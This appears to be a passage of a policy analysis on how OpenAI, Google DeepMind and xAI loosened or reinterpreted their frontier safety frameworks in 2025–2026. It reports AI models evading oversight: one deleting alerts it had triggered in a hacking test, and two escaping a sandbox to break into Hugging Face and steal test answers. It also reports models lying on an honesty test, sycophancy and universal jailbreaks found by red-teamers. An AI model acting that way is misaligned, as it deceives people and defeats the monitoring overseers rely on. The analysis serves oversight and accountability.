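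The removal of persuasion is a less settled case. OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote several critics of the removal, including Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. They also quote an unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI who found the change reasonable because persuasion is vague and hard to test before release.

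Other parts of the framework became stronger. OpenAI began to track AI that speeds up AI research as a separate category, and it added safeguards for models that act against their operators' wishes inside the company, a danger the first version covered in one sentence. The rule for releasing High models changed less than Goldman and Kahn's account suggests. They report that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk and would now release High models with safeguards, but the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released such a model under either version.

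### The conditions of the competitor clause

The second version also adds a section on marginal risk, which contains the competitor clause. If another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger, provided it meets four conditions. A rival can therefore affect how much protection OpenAI requires once a model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but not the threshold itself, which is measured against a fixed 2021 baseline.

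No one outside OpenAI has a formal say in whether the company has met the conditions. The clause uses "we" throughout, which under the framework's general rules means the chief executive or someone he names. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, but only the full board can reverse them. The framework doesn't list the advisory group's members. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell "what we had promised, if we had done it".

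OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the danger has changed, which means confirming that the rival's system is as dangerous as the clause supposes and lacks comparable safeguards. It can do this fairly well for a model with published weights by running the same tests on it as on its own models. If the rival keeps the model on its own servers, OpenAI can send it questions but can't see whether the rival monitors accounts or reports suspicious users. Test results below the High threshold would refute the claim, as would proof of safeguards that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI announced that the exception applies when a rival "releases" such a system, but the clause also covers a system that a rival has developed and not released. It is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm anything about an unreleased model, since it can't use it.

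The clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anyone with an internal record of lowered safeguards could prove a violation by showing that OpenAI made no matching announcement. OpenAI does not have to make the announcement before the change takes effect, name the rival, or describe which safeguards it has lowered.

The clause requires OpenAI to judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk. That judgement is an estimate of what attackers would do, and OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would be meaningful. The best evidence would come from a trial comparing novices who use only the rival's model with novices who also use OpenAI's model under the lower safeguards. If the second group got noticeably further, the judgement would be wrong. Such a trial takes weeks or months. The clause also covers models that act on their own, for which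 the marginal risk argument fails.

Under the clause, OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than the other developer and share information to prove it. Testers could refute OpenAI's claim to have stronger safeguards by attacking both systems with the same effort and getting through OpenAI's defences more easily. The framework doesn't specify who receives the information. The standard may also be very low, because OpenAI is compared with the developer whose carelessness triggered the clause.

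These conditions are mostly looser than the ones METR proposed in 2023. OpenAI doesn't have to try other ways of reducing the danger first or admit that its own work is unsafe. However, it promises a public statement, which goes beyond METR's list of people to notify.

### An invented case

Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to get help with a biological weapon from OpenAI's strongest model, which has reached the High capability threshold. The safeguards stop 95 of them but also block many honest biologists. OpenAI would like to loosen the safeguards, which would then stop only 80 of the 100.

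A rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and hobbyists remove its safeguards within a day. OpenAI spends six weeks testing the rival's model and confirms that it has High capability and no working safeguards. OpenAI's researchers estimate that 80% of the people stopped by OpenAI's own safeguards will get help from the rival's model instead, and that the rest will give up.

| | Helped by OpenAI's model | Helped by the rival's | Total |
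|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After it, safeguards kept | 5 | 76 | 81 |
| After it, safeguards loosened | 20 | 64 | 84 |

Loosening the safeguards adds three people to the total, an increase of about 4%. OpenAI could plausibly decide that this isn't meaningful, announce the change, and point out that it still stops 80 people while the rival stops nobody. It would have met every condition, even though its own model would help four times as many would-be attackers as before.

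The result depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which nobody can measure well. If only 20% of the people turned away would manage to use the rival's model, the total is 24 with the safeguards kept and 36 with them loosened, a 50% increase that would be very hard to call negligible. OpenAI's researchers would have to choose between these estimates while its sales staff lost customers to the rival.

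The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's hardly matters here, because the rival's stop no one. Safeguards that stopped five people out of 100 would still meet it. Once a rival has published its weights, only the judgement about overall risk prevents OpenAI from dropping nearly all its safeguards. If OpenAI did the testing honestly, it would take six weeks, too long for the clause to help the company in the first days after a surprise release, when commercial pressure is probably greatest.

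R1 could not have triggered the exception. It was about as capable as o1, and OpenAI wrote in the new framework that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. A rival model doesn't meet the exception's conditions just by being cheaper, more popular or somewhat better.

It is also unclear whether R1 prompted OpenAI to write the clause. One reason OpenAI gave for the new version was that a growing number of labs were producing frontier models. It referred to "continual frontier AI proliferation", which fits R1 well, but didn't name DeepSeek. Drafts from before 20 January would show whether the clause was already there, but none are public.

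### A race to the bottom or an honest exception

Critics treated the clause as a warning that safety commitments would weaken. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. In the comments that Goldman and Kahn published, neither discussed the four conditions. Their comments are about whether OpenAI can be trusted, since it expects to come under pressure, has written down in advance how it will give way, and will itself judge whether it may.

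Stein-Perlman trusts OpenAI no more than they do, but he thinks the clause is good. He doubts that the company would stay more protective than a careless rival. Still, he would rather have a promise to announce the change and share evidence than no such promise, and he suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. An exception at least lets a lab under pressure relax its safeguards openly, so that governments and customers can respond, instead of having to choose between keeping a burdensome promise and breaking it in secret.

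That defence works only if the open exception is the easiest way to relax safeguards, and in this framework it isn't. When the Safety Advisory Group routinely reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released and what is publicly known of their safeguards. A rival's unprotected model can therefore lower the standard in any routine review, without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment or remain more protective than the rival. The chief executive may also accept the remaining risk. A lab under pressure would have little reason to draw attention to itself by using the clause when it could reach much the same result through an ordinary review.

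OpenAI has apparently never invoked the competitor clause. It would have to announce doing so, and no such announcement had come to light by early December 2026. That may be because no rival's release has met the conditions, or because OpenAI has taken rivals into account in its ordinary reviews instead. It is hard to tell which, because the safeguards reports that could show this are internal, and OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes from them.

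The clause still seems to be in place. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. But in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI still judged its newest model by the framework it had announced in April 2025, and it does not appear to have published a replacement since.

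## Google and xAI: late safety reports and narrowed thresholds, 2025 to 2026

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the model experimental and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after launch, and a longer report in late June. OpenAI had also taken about three weeks to publish its card for deep research that February.

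### What Google had promised to publish

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the version then in force, did not require a public report on each model. The company promised only that it would aim to tell governments if a model crossed a capability threshold and posed an unmitigated material risk. Google had promised more in three sets of pledges to governments, which Nolan and Kahn (2025) describe in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

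At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. The reports would cover tests for dangerous abilities, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. That October, Google accepted a G7 code with a similar duty to report publicly. At Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about how it applies its framework and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, play in assessing its models. It could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public but agreed to share them with its home government.

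None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline. The White House pledge comes closest because it ties the report to a release, so when the report is due depends on what counts as a release. The newsletter Transformer argued in *Google breaks its promises* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly in scope, since Google had described the model as state of the art.

Google told reporters on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It later told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave a timetable. Google would publish one detailed report for each family of models, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and a separate report on dangerous abilities was "coming soon". On this reading, a model that the public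 can already use does not count as released while Google calls it experimental or a preview. Google had used a similar label for Bard two years earlier.

Google had some reason to delay its report, because it released an improved version of the model on 6 May and a long report on a version that lasts six weeks is of limited use. But a preview is as useful to an attacker as a finished product with the same abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below Google's capability thresholds but reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which is set lower as an early warning. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. If Google knew this in March, it was withholding the kind of finding that the White House pledge covered.

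### The lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also complained that the card gave no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part.

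The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say exactly when they tested. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Google had left open since April whether the institute had tested the model, and it still did not say whether the testing had finished before the launch.

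OpenAI's last major model before Gemini 2.5 Pro was GPT-4.5, released on 27 February, and DeepSeek had released R1 two months before Google's launch. Nobody quoted by Nolan and Kahn blames either release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, blamed a general "competitive rush to dominate the field", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the pressure to be first had grown. The Trump administration had also rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which left Google with less reason to expect anyone in Washington to enforce a promise made to Biden's White House. Google weakened its promise by reporting late and by reading "release" narrowly, but there is no sign that a rival's surprise release caused this.

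### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think without releasing a model card. Deep Think is a mode in which the model spends much more computing time on each question. The new version solved 84.6% of the abstract puzzles in the test ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini 3 Pro had solved 31.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best rival in the comparison Google published in *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, had solved 68.8%.

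Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which was then in force, Google assesses the risks of each new frontier model and reassesses them if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that its further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

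On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, it called the new model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think update. Its first answer to the Midas Project was therefore wrong, or at best very loose. (The new model's card does describe it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro".)

The correction weakens one defence of Google. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had argued that critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to pay for enough computing time could already get even more out of existing models. In his view, labs should test each model with a large computing budget from the start, and a mode like Deep Think would then add little new danger. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a post by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this argument and points out that people made it when they thought only the mode had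 changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% on the same puzzles without Deep Think. So the new model accounts for about 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the new Deep Think, and the extra computing time accounts for the rest.

A jump from 31% to 85% certainly looks like a material increase in performance, but Mowshowitz reports that Google held that the update did not trigger the framework's requirements. Google could point to a passage that lets it skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", and the framework sets no numerical threshold for what counts as material. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, found that vague commitments often make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

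The framework requires Google to carry out an assessment but not to publish it, so critics who thought it required publication had a weaker case. The duty to publish comes from the pledges to governments. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that companies escape scrutiny if they publish nothing, while those that disclose risks face it. That gives a lab a reason not to publish, whatever its rivals release.

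The eventual results were fairly reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think mode, in which the model crossed no capability threshold. It was still above the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had been. On a set of AI research tasks, it averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from 1.04. It cut one script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of whether a model understands its own situation, which no earlier model had solved consistently.

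Google did not say in the card when it ran these tests. If it finished them before 12 February, it was only publication of the results that came a week late. If it finished them later, people were using the model before Google had completed the assessment that its framework appears to require.

The nearest rival releases, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in the same month. Google was watching Anthropic, since it compared its scores with those of Opus 4.6, and it was well ahead on one benchmark. But no source suggests that Google moved the launch or shortened its tests in response.

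### Google's framework from version 2.0 to 3.1

Google revised its framework twice between these launches and the summer of 2026.

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Well above 2020–2024 rates, for example double | Well above "historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
| Reassessing updated models | Regular tests, and tests after an exceptional gain | After a material gain | After a material gain that could undermine the earlier case for safety |
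| Rivals' safeguards count in release decisions | Not mentioned | Yes, for misuse | Yes, for misuse |
| Recommended security at misuse thresholds | Level 2 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation | Level 2 | Level 2 with extra measures |
| Yearly duty | None | Update the framework | Review the framework |

The research threshold is the clearest example of a promise that became harder to check. In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example by "2x". Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, which removed the figure and the reference to 2020–2024. Version 3.0 also removed the word "can", so on a plain reading a model that could double the pace of research does not cross the threshold until someone has used it to do so.

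If AI research sped up by 40% a year for three years, it would end up moving at 2.7 times its original pace, well past the old figure. But someone who took the previous year as the historical rate would see an increase of only 40%, and could argue that this is not substantial. The old figure was only an illustration, but outsiders could have held Google to it.

Version 3.0 also introduced a competitor clause for releases. When Google decides whether a model with dangerous misuse abilities is safe enough to release, it may now use the marginal risk argument and consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. One of Google's examples involves a rival with weaker safeguards than its own, but Google does not require the rival's safeguards to be weaker. Unlike OpenAI under its own clause, Google does not have to announce that it has relied on a rival's model.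 Google does not consider other developers' models when it decides whether to release models that could accelerate AI research, where the marginal risk argument is weaker.

Under version 2.0, a response plan could include putting a model "on hold" until adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 omits that phrase, but Google still promises not to release a model that has crossed a threshold until an internal body has approved its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 also extended that review from models in "general availability" to all external deployments, including previews like the one in March 2025.

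Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared the versions commitment by commitment, using a language model for much of the coding. Zhu counted 17 commitments weakened or removed, 7 strengthened and 8 added between versions 2.0 and 3.0, and 6 weakened, 10 strengthened and 11 added between 3.0 and 3.1.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds lower thresholds that require a risk assessment when a model could cause significant harm that falls short of severe. One of them covers models that are aware enough of their situation, and good enough at evading oversight, to undermine human control. Version 3.0 had treated that danger as illustrative only. Google also raised its recommended security, with measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a researcher at GovAI, calls the version a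 meaningful improvement but notes that Google does not say who can block a release or when outside experts will be involved.

One of the few commitments Google weakened is the clause at issue in the Deep Think dispute. Since April 2026, a big performance gain has required a full reassessment only if Google also believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google's position on Deep Think would have been much easier to defend if this wording had been in force two months earlier. The changelog lists only "more detail on our risk management process".

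Google may have written its interpretation into the text after being criticised for it. It may also have been fitting the text to new laws, since the GovAI researcher thinks the new process makes it easier to see how Google meets its regulatory duties, including the duty to reassess updated models. Neither explanation involves a rival. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos the same spring, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the month before version 3.0, but only the timing connects either release to Google's revisions. Zhu's collection, completed in September 2026, contains no version after 3.1.

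### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed at Seoul and so owed a framework by the French summit in February 2025. It published a draft on 10 February that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. The full version followed on 20 August, six months late. It no longer promised that outside testers would probe xAI's safeguards, as the draft had. DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the deadline, but xAI had had nine months to write the document, and no one has suggested that R1 held it up.

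The August framework set a rare numerical limit that anyone could check. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they know to be false when a prompt pushes them to. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. It is true that people rarely ask a coding assistant for its opinions. But they do rely on it to report honestly what it has changed and whether the tests passed, and Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater with models that act on their own. The wording doesn't help xAI either. In the December 2025 text that Zhu quotes, the company accepts "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" as its criterion for deploying a system, and the sentence makes no exception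 for coding models. xAI either broke its promise or invented an exception after one week.

xAI's next test result was closer to its limit. Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The figure is almost certainly a dishonesty rate, because xAI's limit applies to dishonesty and 49% can be just below it only as the share of lies. If only 49% of answers were honest, the other 51% would be lies or evasions, and the model might well have been over the limit.

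A dishonesty rate of 49% narrowly meets the rule. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance would typically shift such a score by about 1.6 percentage points, so a second run could easily have put the model over the limit. The limit was also very lenient, since a model could lie in nearly half its answers and still pass.

In June 2026 xAI replaced the number in its framework with "risk acceptance criteria" for each danger, with a margin of security. No test score can show that xAI has violated these criteria. Zhu counts 24 commitments weakened or removed in that revision, 10 strengthened and 10 added. The previous revision, in December 2025, weakened only one commitment, strengthened three and added five. xAI published no changelog for any of its revisions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade and moved it from fourth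 place to seventh.

Regulation is more likely than any rival's release to have influenced these revisions. xAI published the December version two days before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, and in the June version it adopted the European Union's term "systemic risk". Regulation doesn't explain why xAI gave up a numerical limit, which it could have kept alongside the new language, but no source connects that change to a competitor.

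The same is true of Grok 4.1 and Grok Code Fast 1. xAI released Grok 4.1 the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro and may have wanted to be first, but nobody has reported that it changed its testing to do so. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Grok Code Fast 1 came out, but xAI wrote its limit after GPT-5's release. xAI must also have nearly finished Grok Code Fast 1 by then, and could have run the test before it published the limit.

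## Gemini 3, OpenAI's "code red" and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red", the phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. He told them to concentrate on ChatGPT and promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, would come out the following week, as Goldman reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own sources and reported that work on autonomous agents and advertising would be delayed.

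Gemini 3 probably counts as a release shock. It clearly changed OpenAI's plans, though it is less certain that OpenAI expected a weaker model. Google credited part of the improvement to pretraining, the first stage of training, which some researchers thought could yield few further gains. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, mentions speculation that this surprised OpenAI. By 11 December Altman was saying that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures "less than feared", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal code red*, so he had evidently feared a larger effect. However, OpenAI has declared more than one code red. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company does so whenever it wants everyone to focus on one thing.

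### The launch date of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been 97 days.

About a week before GPT-5.2 launched, unnamed sources told The Verge (2025) that OpenAI had planned to release it later in December but had moved the launch up to the 9th because of pressure from competitors. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes the report. The date was wrong by only two days, so the sources probably knew the plan. If they did, OpenAI moved the launch by less than three weeks. Other outlets, such as 9to5Mac, repeated the claim, but they were quoting The Verge and add no evidence.

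OpenAI executives overruled some employees who asked for a later launch to allow time to improve the model, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The article doesn't mention safety tests, so their complaint differed from the one OpenAI's testers had made about GPT-4o.

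OpenAI denied rushing the release. Fidji Simo, who runs its products, told reporters that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Max Schwarzer, who leads work on the later stages of training, also said the company had planned the release for a long time, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. Selected customers had been trying the model for "several weeks", and Kahn points out that OpenAI must therefore have finished it before Altman's memo.

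Google's release probably brought the launch of GPT-5.2 forward. The evidence is anonymous, but it comes from two news organisations, and OpenAI's denials don't really contradict it. Altman's memo already promised the model for the following week, so OpenAI had chosen that week by the time he declared the code red. Simo can therefore be right about the code red even if Gemini 3, which came out 13 days before the memo, had moved the date. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that OpenAI's executives also said it would be incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3. But they argued from the many months of work behind the model, which explains why OpenAI had a model to release but not why it didn't wait another week or two.

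### How much testing GPT-5.2 had

Moving a launch date breaks no promise in OpenAI's framework. It would weaken the company's commitments if the lost days came out of safety testing, and neither the Journal nor Kahn reports how long the safety staff had. Simo said OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. If customers had the model for several weeks, the safety staff could have had it for as long, compared with the nine days that a source reported for GPT-4o. (The customers may have had an earlier version, though.)

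Some of the test results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which compares a later model with its predecessors. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, had early access to GPT-5.2. OpenAI also ran the model on its Cyber Range, a set of simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without help. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

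| Model | Passed, of 11 older scenarios | Passed, of 4 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 7 | Not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 10 | 2 |

OpenAI reports a 47% pass rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is correct only if the four scenarios it never attempted count as failures. The model passed 64% of the scenarios it attempted, which is still below the pass rate of the previous month's coding model.

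OpenAI lists GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex as the releases for which it added scenarios to this test. It had expanded the test only a month before GPT-5.2 and had little reason to do so again given that model's results, so GPT-5.2's absence from the list may not be a sign of hurry.

GPT-5.2 also reached no new capability threshold. OpenAI was already treating the GPT-5 series as High for biological and chemical weapons, with safeguards in place, and GPT-5.2 stayed below High for cybersecurity. OpenAI could therefore bring the launch forward without first finishing any new safeguards. This makes the launch rather poor evidence about whether OpenAI would keep an inconvenient safety commitment, although it is good evidence about timetables.

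### What the code red asked of ChatGPT

The memo may have affected safety more through its instructions for ChatGPT. Altman's first priority was "better use of user signals", meaning training the model on the answers people prefer. He wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and where Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI.

OpenAI had relied heavily on this kind of training for GPT-4o. According to the Journal article in Low, some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. GPT-4o became so sycophantic that families of users who killed themselves or became delusional have sued the company. Altman thinks OpenAI has dealt with the worst of the problem. The company says it balances users' feedback against expert review. Simo said GPT-5.2 did better than earlier models on tests involving self-harm and emotional reliance.

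OpenAI's framework barely applies to any of this, because it covers only catastrophic harm. A rival's release can thus influence how a lab trains its main product, in a way that clearly matters for users' safety, without the lab breaking any promise in its safety framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex reaches a threshold

Eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's pass marks on all three of its main cybersecurity tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real faults in web applications, and the Cyber Range. OpenAI didn't consider this proof of High capability but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4.

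In November, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card that it expected capabilities to keep rising quickly. By February it had spent months on safeguards against misuse, including automatic monitoring of conversations and identity checks for customers who do a lot of risky security work.

To test these safeguards, OpenAI also hired attackers, who spent 3,526 hours on the part of the monitoring that decides whether a request is dangerous. Working with earlier models rather than GPT-5.3-Codex itself, they found six universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a safeguard across a range of requests, and 14 partial ones. Britain's AI Security Institute built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests if the attacker could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI decided that the hired attackers' jailbreaks were no reason to hold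 the model back, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps. That conclusion is debatable, but OpenAI had clearly prepared for misuse. The dispute that followed was about a different danger, a model that acts against the company's wishes.

### The disputed requirement

The framework lists risks and safeguards for each capability threshold. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model by OpenAI's own staff. One listed risk is more and larger cyberattacks by criminals. The other is that a model could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and its description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

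GPT-5.3-Codex did not have safeguards of the required standard, so The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply.

| | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the requirement | High cybersecurity capability | High cybersecurity capability together with long-range autonomy |
| Support in the text | The safeguards column has no condition | The risk column has one |
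| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI owed the safeguards | OpenAI owed nothing yet |

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the same row. The only risk there that misalignment safeguards could address is the one with the condition attached. At least one independent reader had also found the text unclear before the dispute. Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and added that long-range autonomy might turn out to be the crucial trigger.

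But the appendix on misalignment safeguards counts heavily against OpenAI. It lists several claims OpenAI can make to show that the danger is under control, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. So under the framework, a lack of autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI has to demonstrate it. If a lack of autonomy meant the requirement never applied, there would be no reason to list it. The appendix also describes evaluations that would be suitable evidence because they show that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires.

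OpenAI did not have that evidence. It wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, such as a public test of work in a computer terminal. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but reviewed the activity only after it happened. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate protection under the framework.

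The two readings therefore differ mainly over who carries the burden of proof. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to show that the model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous, while OpenAI's lets the safeguards wait until someone shows that it is. In the same document, OpenAI took the cautious approach to the model's hacking ability, treating it as High because it could not rule High out, but took the opposite approach to autonomy.

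The evidence on autonomy was mixed. CAISI watched the model make progress on hard security problems over tens of hours. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts it had set off, and finished the task, which is very close to the danger in the risk column. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model then failed the scenario. The security company Irregular gave it multi-stage attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes, and it solved none of them. OpenAI may well have been right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it hadn't shown this in the way its framework describes, so the Midas Project's reading is better. The case is still closer than critics such as Calvin, Adler and Mowshowitz allowed, all of whom denied that the text was ambiguous.

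Of the four kinds of weakening, this was a narrower reading of a promise and, in the Midas Project's view, a broken promise. OpenAI wrote in the system card, published the day it released the model, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its meaning more explicit in a later version.

### California and the breach at Hugging Face

The dispute mattered legally because a California law, SB 53, had required large AI developers to follow their own frameworks since January. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). No finding or penalty appears to have become public by early December 2026.

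In July 2026, two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly worked for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that OpenAI could no longer claim its models lacked long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The breach shows that OpenAI had little time to build the protection it had decided it did not yet need, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

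The breach also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, the next threshold up, at which OpenAI promises to halt development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought they had. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but he noted that part of it requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that these models had. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and promised a technical report instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports Politico's finding that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI does not seem to have published the clearer wording it promised in February.

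### Whether a rival explains the reading

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Machine Herald (2026). OpenAI's months of preparation can't have been a response to that launch, though OpenAI may have heard about Anthropic's plans. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding, so the company had a commercial reason to release it promptly.

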